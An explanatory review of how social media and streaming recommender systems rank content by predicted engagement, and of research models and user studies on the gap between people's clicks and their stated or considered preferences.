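# Learning what users want from personalised media, and balancing it against business and public interests

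## How does a personalisation system decide what to show?

A personalisation system, which engineers usually call a recommender system, is software that selects and orders items for each user from a larger pool. It picks the posts in a Facebook feed, the rows of films on Netflix's home page and the next video on YouTube, so two people who open the same app at the same moment see different things. Amazon launched the first widely known large recommender system in the late 1990s, suggesting products that other buyers of the same item had also bought, and Netflix followed in 2000. Social media companies adopted the technique only in the 2010s, as the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan recounts in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023).

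Social media companies began ranking their feeds because there were more posts than users could keep up with. Instagram reported that in 2016, before it ranked its feed, users missed 70% of the posts in it. A search engine can work from the words a person types, but a feed usually has no such request to work from, so the company that runs it has far more freedom over what to show and has to estimate what the person wants.

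### From a pool of candidates to a ranked feed

The broad design is similar across companies, though the details differ. Thorburn, Bengani and Stray reconstructed it from company posts, academic papers and leaked documents in *How Platform Recommenders Work* (2022). The first stage is moderation, in which automated filters remove items that break the law or the platform's own rules. Candidate generation then narrows the remaining items, which may number in the millions, to about 500 that might plausibly interest the user. This step is deliberately rough because a careful model would be too slow at that scale. Ranking scores each candidate and sorts the list. Finally, re-ranking reorders the list so that the top of the feed does not hold ten posts about one political row or five from the same author.

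X, formerly Twitter, offers the closest public view of such a system, because the company has published much of its code. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced the September 2025 release backwards from the finished timeline. Each time a user opens the "For You" feed, the code gathers about 1,700 posts, partly from accounts the user follows and partly from other accounts whose posts resemble those the user has responded to before. It drops duplicates, posts the user has already seen and anything older than 48 hours, then scores the rest. Further filters can remove posts that Grok, the company's language model, has labelled as spam, gore, violence or adult content. Finally, the code adds advertisements and suggested accounts to follow. Bekavac and Mayer could not establish which optional parts of the released code X switches on in practice.

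The scoring step depends on predictions of engagement, meaning recorded actions on an item such as a click, a like, a comment, a share or time spent. X (2026) describes a rewritten version of its system in which a model estimates the probability of fifteen actions. These include liking, replying, reposting, lingering over a post and following its author, as well as negative responses such as tapping "not interested", muting, blocking and reporting.

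These estimates come from past behaviour. In effect, the model works out how people similar to this user reacted to posts similar to this one. Users count as similar mainly if they responded to the same things. Narayanan calculates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of their responses to more than half a million videos. Even with this much data, the predicted probabilities are small. On most platforms, users engage with fewer than 1% of recommended posts, and on TikTok with a little over 5%.

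Companies care about revenue or satisfied customers, but their personalisation systems predict clicks and replies. Narayanan explains that nobody can measure how showing one post in one feed affects next year's revenue, whereas every post gives immediate feedback on whether the user engaged with it. Companies therefore use engagement as a proxy for their larger goals, although it is sometimes a poor one.

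### The value function

A list of fifteen probabilities is not yet a ranking. To compare two posts, the system needs a single number for each, and the formula that produces it is the value function. In most feeds it is chiefly a weighted sum:

score = (weight of action 1 × probability of action 1) + (weight of action 2 × probability of action 2) + …

Suppose a user has a 0.10 chance of liking post A and a 0.01 chance of replying to it. For post B, the chance of a like is 0.04 and the chance of a reply is 0.03. A like has a weight of 1.

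| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if a reply weighs 10 | Score if a reply weighs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post X | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Post Y | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.34 | 0.10 |

Post Y ranks first with the heavier weight on replies, and post X ranks first with the lighter one. The posts tie at a weight of 3, where both score 0.13. The user and the posts are the same in both columns, and the predictions could be perfect in both. The order depends on whether somebody thinks a reply is worth more than three likes, so setting the weights is a judgement about value.

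Companies have weighted these actions very differently. Twitter's 2023 documentation gave a reply 27 times the weight of a like, or 150 times if the post's author then engaged with the reply, according to an analysis that Bekavac and Mayer cite. Facebook gave a reshare 30 times the weight of a like in 2018 and cut that to 1.5 in 2020. Weights can also be negative. X lowers a post's score if the user seems likely to block its author or report it. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* (2023), Narayanan points out that engineers adjust such weights often and store them outside the code. The 2025 release supports this, since all 30 of its weights are set to zero as placeholders. Readers can therefore see which actions X could reward, but can't tell which ones it does.

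Some companies try to set the weights by measurement rather than opinion, tuning them to raise a single overriding figure such as retention, which means whether and how often users come back. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which grew out of a day-long workshop whose 18 participants included staff from seven large platforms, reports that this is hard. Experiments that could settle the weights have to be large, long and numerous, so companies test only a few combinations. Estimates from ordinary usage data are more precise, but hidden differences between users distort them. Even if a company found the best weights for retention, someone would still have to decide that retention is the thing to maximise.

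Systems usually adjust the weighted sum further. Thorburn and colleagues describe extra terms that push down items which moderation has flagged as probable junk, and Cunningham and colleagues say a full ranking formula often has hundreds of additional terms and adjustments. Even small adjustments can change the order of posts. The default settings in X's 2025 code multiply a post's score by 0.75 if it comes from an account the viewer does not follow, and by 0.75 again if it is a reply. If both applied to post Y, its score would fall from 0.34 to 0.19, and it would rank just below post X instead of above it.

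Some companies have recently begun to combine all these stages in one model. In *GenPage*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe a Netflix system that takes a viewer's history as its prompt and generates the entire home page, much as a chatbot generates a paragraph. In a live test, it raised the engagement measure that Netflix uses for launch decisions by 0.24% and responded 20% faster than the old system. According to *Gryphon-v2* (2026), a single model replaced more than 15 candidate generators and two ranking stages at the streaming service Yandex Music, and the number of active users rose by 1.41%.

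Such designs still depend on the company's judgement about value. Netflix assigns a reward to each thing a viewer does. Watching a whole series in one night gets a higher reward than watching ten minutes of a film, and abandoning a title gets a negative one. The model then learns to build pages that collect high rewards. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a report by an expert group at the Knight-Georgetown Institute, describes the same pattern more generally. A company's rules put a value on each kind of past behaviour, and a neural network learns to predict that value for new items. The weights are then in the training data instead of in a formula, which would make them even harder for outsiders to inspect.

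### What counts as wanting something

So far, "what the user wants" has meant what the user is likely to do, which is one of three meanings the phrase can have. A revealed preference is what observers infer a person wants from what they choose or do. A stated preference is what the person says they want when asked, or sets through a control. A considered preference is what the person would want with adequate information, real alternatives and time to reflect. Moehring and colleagues use a similar idea when they define long-term user value by people's "deliberative, forward-looking preferences or aspirations".

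Suppose a man watches clips of street fights for half an hour most nights. His viewing time reveals a preference for them, but in a survey he says he would like to see fewer. After a week with a feed full of good alternatives, his choices might match his earlier viewing, his survey answer or neither. None of the three is quite the same as utility, the value he gets from what he watches, which the system cannot observe directly.

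The border between revealed and stated preference is blurred. Moehring and colleagues treat the two as ends of a spectrum and place purchases and keyword searches towards the stated end, although economists treat a purchase as the textbook case of revealed preference. Cunningham and colleagues class likes as engagement, even though they look like statements of approval, because other people can see them and they do not directly set what appears next.

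Their classification sorts the measurements that platforms use into six types.

| Signal | What it records | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Retention | Whether a person chooses to come back | Daily or monthly active users, number of sessions |
| Engagement | An action on an item | Click, like, comment, watch time |
| Quality score | A rating of the item that does not depend on who is viewing it | Informativeness, toxicity, likelihood of spam |
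| Item-level survey | An answer about one particular item | "Is this post worth your time?" |
| User-level survey | An answer about the whole service, or about the person's general attitudes | A rating of today's experience on YouTube |
| User control | A setting that affects later items | Follow, block, mute a word, "see less like this" |

Retention and engagement are evidence of revealed preference, while controls and most survey answers are evidence of stated preference. Quality scores come from paid raters, fixed rules or software trained on human ratings. They reflect a judgement of the item that a given viewer may not share, so they are evidence of neither kind of preference. No signal in the table records considered preference, so a company that wants to serve it has to infer it, for instance by giving more weight to actions that take effort or thought.

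### Four meanings of "maximise"

Critics often accuse platforms of maximising engagement, and platforms often deny it. Both can be right, because a company can have objectives at four levels, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Suppose a team at a social network raises the weight on replies from 2 to 10.

- **Value function.** The change itself happens here, in the formula that ranks individual posts. The quantities are predictions, such as the probability that this user replies to this post.
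- **Launch test.** The team gives the new weight to a random set of users, typically for one or two weeks, and compares their clicks, views and quality scores with everyone else's. The result informs the decision to release the change.
- **Holdout goal.** A holdout experiment leaves a random group without the team's changes for much longer, typically 6 to 12 months. The gap between that group and the other users shows whether the changes had a lasting effect, for example on how many people use the service each day.
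- **Company goal.** Management watches totals for the whole service, such as daily active users, revenue or the share of views that go to posts which break the rules.

A change can succeed at one level and fail at the next. Facebook found that sending more notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year. TikTok's key measures are retention and time spent, but it ranks videos by predicting whether a user will like, comment on or watch them. The claims "TikTok maximises retention" and "TikTok maximises likes and viewing" therefore don't contradict each other, because they describe different levels of one system. Netflix's 0.24% comes from a launch test, and a year-long holdout might give a different result.

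### Whose value

A company goal can serve the user, the firm or society. Individual value is what the user gets, such as a cookery video that shows a beginner how to fix a dinner that has gone wrong. Business value goes to the firm, as when a streaming service recommends a series that keeps a subscriber paying for another month. Societal value is an effect on people or institutions beyond the individual user. If a news app shows residents an accurate report on a local election that they would never have searched for, the town's voters are better informed, which also benefits neighbours who do not have the app.

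*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) counts users, content producers, platforms and non-users among the stakeholders in these systems. Users want something worth their time. Creators, from individuals to newspapers, need an audience, and can lose it overnight when the system's weights change. Advertisers pay for attention and care about what appears beside their advertisements. Owners need the system to be useful to them, though not always financially. Public service media, meaning broadcasters and publishers with a legal or chartered duty to serve the public, have other aims. The results also affect members of the public who don't use the service.

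These interests overlap a good deal, since a feed that bores its users does little for the business or the public, but they also conflict. Stray and colleagues give the example of entertaining content, which satisfies a user now, and informative content, which may do the same user more good later and also benefit society. The conflict depends partly on how a firm earns its money. Moehring and colleagues argue that services funded by advertising have strong reasons to maximise predicted engagement, because more time on the service means more advertisements and more data for targeting them. A subscription service depends on people not cancelling. Even on services with advertising, a separate system usually picks the advertisements, so the feed's value function may have no term for revenue. The commercial interest can still influence the feed through the choice of which user actions to reward.

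A published list of weights would not explain why each weight was chosen. According to Thorburn and colleagues, a ranking score is meant to capture some combination of value to the user, the content provider, the platform and society, but the formula contains only actions and numbers. The same weight of 10 on replies might reflect a belief that people enjoy conversation, that conversation brings them back to see more advertisements, or that public argument is good for a democracy.

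## When does behaviour fail to show what a person wants?

A feed ranked by predicted clicks and viewing time serves its users well only if what they do is a good guide to what they want. Economists call this the revealed-preference assumption, and Paul Samuelson introduced the theory behind it in 1938. Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019), in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, explain that a shopper who buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another reveals that she prefers the one she bought.

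Choices reveal a preference only if they are consistent. Under Samuelson's weak axiom, someone who picks a documentary when a comedy is available must never pick the comedy when the documentary is available. A later, stronger axiom also rules out longer cycles, such as choosing the documentary over the comedy, the comedy over the football and the football over the documentary. In 1967 Afriat proved that a finite record of purchases satisfies a slightly relaxed version of this stronger axiom exactly when the shopper could have been maximising some utility function.

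A man who chooses crisps over salad every evening passes the test of consistent choice, even if he regrets it every morning. Samuelson originally excluded such regrets because he wanted to define preference through choice alone, "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis", and so avoid mental states altogether. Most economists did not follow him, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and the usual view now is that preferences are in the mind and choices are evidence of them.

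A company that ranks by engagement therefore needs people's choices to reflect their actual interests, as well as to be consistent. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How are Preferences Revealed?*, call these interests normative preferences. Choices often do reflect them, as when a ten-year-old picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla. The paper names five circumstances in which it is riskier to infer interests from choices: people accept a default instead of choosing, the options are complicated, people have little experience of the outcome, somebody is marketing the options to them, or the benefits and drawbacks come at different times.

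Defaults can have a large effect on behaviour. At four companies, 25% to 43% of new staff had joined the retirement savings plan after six months when they had to sign up for it. When the company enrolled them unless they opted out, the figure was 86% to 96%. The workers' real interests probably did not depend on how they were enrolled. Feeds also use defaults, such as autoplay, and a video that amuses someone now may make them lose an hour of sleep later.

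### Two selves and a bowl of crisps

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) ask what happens when a company assumes that behaviour shows what people want. In their opening example, a party guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps, and the host has to decide whether to refill it. The guest may love crisps, or he may be hoping that the host will move the bowl. If he had emptied a bowl of salad instead, the host could safely refill it, but a host who considers only how much people eat would refill the bowl in both cases.

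Their model of a feed splits the user into two decision-makers. The impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen, while the reflective self looks ahead and decides whether to open the app. Items arrive one at a time, and four quantities determine how the session goes.

- **p, the pull of "one more"**, is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self. The user then moves straight to the next item without considering whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call this quality moreishness.
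- **q, the span of interest**, is the chance after each item that the reflective self still wants to continue. Once it has had enough, it gets nothing from further items.
- **v, the value per item**, is what the reflective self gets on average from an item while it is still interested.
- **W, the value of time elsewhere**, is what the user could have gained by doing something else for the length of one item.

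A session has two phases. During the first, the reflective self wants to be there. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item brings a net gain of v − W. In the second phase the reflective self has had enough, but the user can't leave until an item fails to hook the impulsive self. That takes a further p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs W, because the user gives up other activities and gets nothing in return. Adding the two phases gives the expected utility of a session, E[S], and its expected length, E[T]:

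E[S] = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

E[T] = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If the first formula gives a negative number, the reflective self does not open the app, and both utility and session length are zero.

Suppose time elsewhere is worth 1 per item, each item is worth 2, and the reflective self has an 80% chance of wanting to continue after each one (W = 1, v = 2, q = 0.8). The first phase then lasts five items and is worth 5 to the user. The table shows what happens if the company makes the feed harder to put down without making it better.

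| Pull of "one more" (p) | Utility of a session | Length of a session |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 9 |
| 5/6 | 0 | 10 |
| Above 5/6 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

As p rises, sessions double in length, which the company sees as success. Then one more small increase makes the user go "cold turkey". Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p varies, the feed with the longest sessions always leaves the user with zero utility, because the company can keep lengthening sessions until they are worth nothing to the user. The company in the model is trying to make its users happy, but fails because it takes long sessions as a sign of happiness.

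The collapse depends on users knowing roughly what a visit will be worth before they open the app. Someone who underestimated the pull of a feed with p = 0.9 might keep returning for sessions that last 14 items and leave them 4 worse off each time. The model also assumes the feed doesn't change the user, so it leaves out habits that grow stronger with use.

### Why session data can't tell crisps from salad

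When there is no pull and each item has a fixed value, revealed preference works, because sessions can lengthen only if interest lasts longer. Longer sessions then mean happier users. For example, if the pull (p) stays at zero and better content raises q, which determines how long interest lasts, from 0.8 to 8/9, sessions grow from 5 items to 9 and utility rises from 5 to 9. If p instead rises from 0 to 0.8 while q stays at 0.8, the company sees the same increase in session length, but utility falls from 5 to 1.

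Looking beyond the average session length may not help, because p and q have the same effect on how long sessions last. A feed with p = 0.5 and q = 0.6 produces the same mix of short and long sessions as a feed with those values swapped, with an average of 3.5 items. Yet a session is worth 1.5 to the user on the first feed and 0.5 on the second.

Return visits are better evidence because the reflective self controls them, but they are still weak. In the model, a user comes back whenever a visit is worth more than zero, so a person who gains 5 from each visit and a person who gains 1 look equally loyal. A company that tunes its feed for retention would learn that its service is worth something to these people, but not how much.

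Moreishness is not always bad. A gripping drama can be both more enjoyable and harder to stop watching than a dull one, and Kleinberg and colleagues allow for content whose value rises with its moreishness. Suppose that in the worked example v = 2 + p. Utility now climbs from 5 at p = 0 to about 6.5 at p = 0.55, then drops to zero at about p = 0.9. Session length rises throughout, so it is a good guide to utility up to about p = 0.55 and a bad one beyond that.

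Engagement can also mislead when the impulsive self plays no part. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the most engaging content is not the most useful, it either has a stronger pull or keeps people interested for longer while giving them less per item. Their example of the second case is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. With p = 0, q = 0.9 and v = 1.3, a session lasts 10 items and is worth 3 to the user, whereas a session on the original feed was worth 5 and lasted half as long.

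Optimising for engagement works nearly as well as optimising for utility if no content has much pull and all of it has about the same value. But companies usually don't know whether their content meets these conditions. Unlike restaurants, which can find out what is in their food, platforms have little direct information about what their users get from an item.

Software that infers what people want from their behaviour may also err consistently towards impulse. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) argues that fast, emotional reactions are more frequent than considered judgements and vary less from person to person, which makes them easier to predict. Software trained to predict behaviour will therefore learn these reactions best, and the feed will fill with whatever triggers them. Lerman bases this argument on cognitive science and has not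 measured the effect on a platform. If the argument is right, a company could end up serving people's impulses over their considered preferences without anyone intending it.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using other evidence to find out where engagement data can be trusted, rather than discarding it. A company could survey users to see whether the changes that lengthen sessions also make people more satisfied, and ask how long they had meant to stay. In the worked example with p = 0.8, the user wants 5 items and consumes 9, and the gap of 4 reflects the feed's pull. Closing that gap should not become the goal, though, because people who never visit also have no unwanted use.

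Design changes can also help test whether users are still interested or merely hooked. If a feed suggests a break, interested users will carry on, while those who are merely hooked get a chance to leave. If many users leave at that point, that suggests the feed has a strong pull. If autoplay increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, gossip is probably more moreish. A company can also track the number of visitors alongside session length. When sessions get longer but fewer people come, the people with better things to do may be leaving. The design tests depend on assumptions about how breaks and autoplay affect people, which behavioural data alone can't confirm.

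### Users who never see what they would love

People with no inner conflict can still fail to reveal what they want, because they cannot choose items the system never shows them. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models this case with users who know what they want. On each visit, they see two items and take the one they value more, or neither if they prefer something else. Everybody finds popular items fairly good, while most people find niche items mildly disappointing and a few love them.

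In this model, engagement means the user picks one of the two items shown. If enthusiasts for the niche items are rare enough, a company gets the most engagement by always showing everyone two popular items. A company that does this never discovers who the enthusiasts are.

Besbes and colleagues propose a policy that starts by offering one popular item and one niche item. After each visit, the system updates its estimate of the chance that the user is an enthusiast. If the estimate falls below its starting value, the system offers two popular items from then on. Ordinary users lose little from the trial. When popular items have a value of 1 and enthusiasts are very rare, the chance that an ordinary user picks anything falls from 84% to 76% during the trial, and for about nine in ten of these users the trial ends after a single visit.

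How much engagement the policy loses depends on how much the company values later visits. If the company values only the current visit, the policy reduces engagement by 10.6% and raises average utility by 29.3%. If each visit counts for 1% less than the one before, engagement falls by only 0.12% and utility rises by 53.4%. As the company gives later visits still more weight, the loss of engagement approaches zero while the gain in utility remains, so the policy comes close to the best possible result on both.

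This is possible because a delighted user and a mildly pleased one each count as one pick in engagement data. But the size of the gain comes from an extreme assumption. In the model, the rarer enthusiasts are, the more they enjoy a niche item, so if they make up 1% of users, the item is worth 99 to each of them. Average utility rises by half because a tiny group gains enormously while everyone else loses slightly. This is a good reason to experiment with what people see, but it doesn't show how much utility is being lost in real feeds. Besbes and colleagues also simulated less extreme tastes and a company that knew nothing about those tastes in advance. When enthusiasts were rare, a patient company could again raise utility a good deal for a very small loss of engagement.

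Besbes and colleagues' remedy still relies on revealed preference, since the system treats picking a niche item as a sign that the user values it. If users picked niche items only because they were hard to resist, the same policy would find the people with the least self-control and keep serving them more of those items. The paper leaves inconsistent preferences to future research, so its result doesn't show that a company could escape the two-selves problem while giving up so little.

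### Enrichment against temptation

Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, bring inner conflict into the choice between items. Kleinberg and colleagues were concerned with how long people stay, which suits an endless feed. Anwar and colleagues are concerned with what people pick, and have services like YouTube and Netflix in mind. In their model, each item offers a given user some enrichment, which is the value of consuming it, and some temptation, which is its immediate appeal. They leave open whether enrichment means long-term benefit, a stated preference or something else. The user picks the option with the highest choice score:

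choice score = c × enrichment + (1 − c) × temptation

The weight c, between 0 and 1, is how much enrichment counts at the moment of choosing. The options always include something outside the service, and these alternatives matter a great deal. One of the three authors ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, a nearly four-hour film, as a first DVD from Netflix and sent it back unwatched four months later. The author finally saw it on a 15-hour flight, with little else to do.

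Suppose a user has a c of 0.25, and a video service can recommend either a demanding documentary or a popular science show. The numbers below are invented, but the situations follow examples from Anwar and colleagues.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| Popular science show | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Online gambling | 0 | 7 | 5.25 |
| Revising for an exam | 10 | 2 | 4 |

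If the user would otherwise gamble, recommending the documentary does no good, because gambling beats it by 5.25 to 3 and leaves the user with an enrichment of 0. The science show is a better recommendation because it beats gambling and gives the user 6. But if the user is a student who would otherwise revise, the documentary is the better recommendation even though the student would turn it down. The student then keeps revising, which is worth 10, whereas the science show would draw them away from it.

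The remedy is to judge a recommendation by what the user will end up doing. Anwar and colleagues prove that the best strategy is to recommend, in each round, the item that leads to the highest expected enrichment, counting the cases where the user does something else instead. The proof assumes that the company knows how enriching and tempting every option is, on and off the service, and is unsure only which alternative the user has at that moment.

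In this model, an extra recommendation can make things worse because a tempting item may displace a better choice, whereas standard theory assumes that a user can always ignore it. Kleinberg and colleagues reach a related conclusion when they extend their own model to a page of thumbnails. If each thumbnail has a 10% chance of tempting the impulsive self, a page of ten has a 65% chance that at least one will.

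Since no company has all this knowledge, Anwar and colleagues estimate enrichment and temptation by comparing ratings with choices. They assume that people give enrichment more weight when they rate something than when they pick it, because rating involves more reflection. The method also needs a rough estimate of how enriching users' other activities are, which a company might get from a short survey.

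In simulations with 1,000 artificial users, this approach beat recommending by enrichment alone, by temptation alone, by ratings and by clicks. When life outside the service was less enriching and more tempting, recommending by clicks did better than recommending by ratings, because it at least kept people away from worse activities. A further test used real ratings from the film site MovieLens, but the data did not include which films users had been offered, so Anwar and colleagues simulated the offers. They also assumed that temptation did not influence the ratings, then compared the algorithms in a simulation built from their model's estimates. The test therefore shows only that the method works if people behave as the model assumes.

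### Is the reflective self the real one?

An obvious objection to the two-selves model is that it assumes its conclusion. Its formula for utility counts the reflective self's value but leaves out any pleasure the impulsive self gets, so once the reflective self has had enough, an hour of silly videos is a pure loss by definition. A critic could say that Kleinberg and colleagues declared the more earnest self to be the true one, rather than discovering a conflict between engagement and what people want.

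Kleinberg and colleagues accept that one could describe a person as having two inconsistent sets of preferences, but they explicitly side with the long-run self and treat impulses as obstacles to what the person actually wants. They do so because they are trying to explain why people do things in the moment that they don't want to do, like the guest who keeps eating crisps while hoping that the host will take them away, and why many users seem to regret the time they spend online. It would be hard to explain what such a person regrets using a model that gave both selves equal standing.

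Beshears and colleagues give a stronger defence, using an example about timing. A task takes 4 units of effort and brings a benefit of 6 one period later. The person gives everything in the future half the weight of the present. Well in advance, the task seems worth doing, since half of 6 minus half of 4 is 1. When the moment comes, the effort counts in full and the benefit still counts by half, so the task is worth 3 − 4 = −1 and the person puts it off. The person's choices made ahead of time and those made on the spot reveal different preferences, and behaviour can't show which to follow. A company that relies on what people do during a session is therefore also taking a side, by favouring the preferences revealed on the spot.

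A stronger pull can leave the user worse off even if we give the impulsive self some credit. Suppose each extra item is worth 0.4 to the user, even after the reflective self has had enough. In the worked example with p = 0.8, a session is then worth 2.6 instead of 1, still well below the 5 it was worth with no pull. A stronger pull would benefit the user only if the extra items were worth more than W, the value of time elsewhere. So the critic has to claim that silly videos are better than whatever else the person would be doing, not just that they are fun. That may be true in a waiting room, but it is less likely at one in the morning.

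Anwar and colleagues face a similar charge of paternalism. They reply that their system imposes no outside moral standard and that every recommender has to choose which self to serve. Whether considered judgement deserves priority in general is a further philosophical question, but as a practical test they suggest letting users choose at the start between their system and one based on engagement. They predict that users would always choose theirs, because it better serves the self that makes the choice. That prediction depends on when the company asks, because a user halfway through a gripping series might choose on impulse.

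## How far apart are what people say and what they do?

Researchers can use models to show how behaviour might mislead a company, but they need measurements to find out how often it does. Ideally, they would record what people do with each post and then ask whether they had wanted to see it. But platforms keep most records of behaviour to themselves, so outside researchers usually compare people's answers with the feed an algorithm has built from their behaviour.

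### Twitter users rate their feeds

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people wanted the tweets that Twitter's algorithm picked for them. In February 2023, a few months before Twitter became X, the researchers recruited 806 Americans who used the site at least a few times a week. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm had picked for each person and hid them from that person. The researchers also fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it when they used Twitter. Some people took part more than once, so there were 1,730 pairs of feeds.

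| | Newest first | Twitter's algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| All tweets: wanted | 63% | 65% |
| All tweets: unwanted | 13% | 13% |
| Political tweets: wanted | 60% | 56% |
| Political tweets: unwanted | 16% | 22% |

The remaining answers were "indifferent". Milli and colleagues express the differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's average answers vary. Participants rated the algorithm's tweets 0.06 standard deviations higher overall than those in the newest-first feed, but its political tweets 0.18 lower. Researchers usually call anything under about 0.2 small. The two feeds held similar numbers of political tweets, so participants must have rated the algorithm's non-political tweets higher on average.

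People's behaviour favoured Twitter's algorithm more clearly than their statements did. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it, but by people's own account it barely improved on showing them the newest tweets. The newest-first feed was a demanding comparison, though, because people had already chosen the accounts in it.

The algorithm had its largest effect on anger. Participants thought that 26% of the tweets it picked expressed at least some anger, compared with 18% of the newest tweets, and the average level of anger was 0.47 standard deviations higher. Among political tweets, the share expressing anger was 62% for the algorithm's picks and 52% for the newest tweets. The algorithm also picked more tweets that attacked people on the other political side, and its picks made readers feel worse about their opponents.

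The study did not test whether people disliked the political tweets because the tweets were angry. The algorithm also doubled the share of right-leaning tweets among the political tweets that left-leaning participants saw, from 8% to 16%. Those participants might have disliked the right-leaning tweets even if they were polite.

The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users overall, and they considered each tweet far more carefully than people do while scrolling. The researchers also did not track which tweets each participant clicked on, so their results show how people rate a feed built from behaviour. That is only indirect evidence of how often a person's clicks and answers disagree.

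### A timeline built from people's answers

Milli and colleagues then used the answers to build a third timeline for each person. They scored each tweet 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the ten highest-scoring tweets out of roughly twenty, breaking ties at random. The tweets in this timeline were happier than those in the algorithm's, and less angry, sad, anxious and partisan.

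Following people's answers also had the side effect of showing them fewer tweets from their political opponents, which was the main reason the timeline was less partisan. Attacks on the reader's own side became rarer, but attacks on the other side remained about as common.

The random tie-breaking mattered a good deal because people wanted about 64% of the tweets, or nearly 13 out of 20. A typical person wanted more tweets than there were places for, so chance decided which of them got in. When the researchers instead broke ties in favour of tweets that did not attack the other side, they greatly reduced the hostile content without increasing the share of tweets from the reader's own side. Because this changed only how ties were broken, people had rated the hostile tweets no higher than the tweets that replaced them.

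The side effect may also depend on the small pool of tweets. Twitter's algorithm had picked about half of them for engagement, so there may have been few civil tweets from the other side to choose from. People might accept more tweets from their opponents if they had a better selection.

### Race and religion on Facebook

Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, found the opposite pattern for race and religion. They argue that people favour their own group most when they act quickly, so an algorithm trained on quick reactions learns a bias that its users would not endorse on reflection.

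In a laboratory test of this idea, 981 people chose four films from recommendations by strangers, whose names suggested their race and sex. Participants given 15 minutes and a slow clock picked films recommended by members of their own group 1.4 percentage points more often than other films. Among those given five minutes and a clock that counted down in milliseconds, the difference was 3.1 points. A second test with 753 white men found no clear favouritism at either speed. In both tests, however, an algorithm trained on the hurried choices ranked own-group recommendations higher than one trained on the unhurried choices did.

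The researchers then asked 662 American Facebook users to share their screens and rate each friend's post in the first 60 items of their feeds, from 1 ("can skip") to 7 (definitely want to see). Among posts that people wanted to see equally, Facebook ranked those by friends of the user's own race 1.19 places higher on average. Among 200 users in India, where the researchers compared Hindus and Muslims, the difference was 1.11 places. They detected no bias in Facebook's friend suggestions, and users say they decide more carefully whom to add as a friend.

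For 104 of the Americans, Agan and colleagues also recorded the last ten posts each person had reacted to or commented on. This let them compare what people said, what the algorithm showed and what people did.

| Ten posts per person | Share by people of the user's own race |
|---|---|
| Those the user most wanted to see | 44.7% |
| Those at the top of the feed | 50.5% |
| Those the user last reacted to or commented on | 59.9% |

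The researchers did not re-rank anyone's feed, but these figures suggest that a feed based on ratings would have shown people more posts by friends of other races. Some of the gap between the first and last rows may reflect politeness more than bias, since people may feel obliged to like a cousin's wedding photographs, for example, whether or not they wanted to see them.

So following people's answers would have brought in more posts from the other group on Facebook but fewer on Twitter. Milli and colleagues suggest that people favour their own political side partly on purpose, whereas racial or religious favouritism is more often automatic. The content of the posts may also explain the difference. A friend of another race might be posting about a holiday, while a stranger from the other party may be arguing against the reader's views. Neither study can separate these explanations, but together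 the studies show that asking people what they want will not reliably make feeds more mixed.

### News quality and personal values

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) compared people's quick reactions with their considered answers. Americans aged 18 to 24 had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts and react as they normally would. They then looked at eight different posts of the same kinds and divided ten coins among them, according to how much they wanted similar posts in their ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources, such as established news outlets and fact-checkers, than to low-quality ones, such as conspiracy pages. But while scrolling, they had not engaged with high-quality sources any more often than with low-quality ones.

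This study can't show how common the gap is, because the researchers wanted to interview people who showed one and deliberately excluded those who did not. The comparison of coins with reactions also comes from the 20 people who remained, so the selection helped to produce the result.

Only four people were excluded for having no gap, but this is weak evidence that nearly everyone has one, because the threshold was low. A person counted as having a gap if they engaged with a low-quality post and gave that kind of content no more than one coin. Ten coins spread evenly over eight posts come to 1.25 each, so someone who gave one coin to a conspiracy post may have been almost indifferent to it.

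In the interviews, each participant used a pool of 15 posts to arrange a news feed for an imagined young activist, free thinker or conservative. The participants' feeds resembled a ranking by total engagement less than randomly ordered feeds did, and put more trustworthy sources near the top. They also mixed left-wing and right-wing sources about as much as the engagement ranking did. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that following stated preferences need not create echo chambers.

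The participants were deciding what somebody else ought to see, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with what happened on Twitter. Eleven of the 20 mentioned accuracy as a guiding value and only five mentioned entertainment. In Milli and colleagues' study, by contrast, nearly half the participants said entertainment was their main reason for using Twitter. People may well choose a more serious feed for an imaginary stranger than for themselves.

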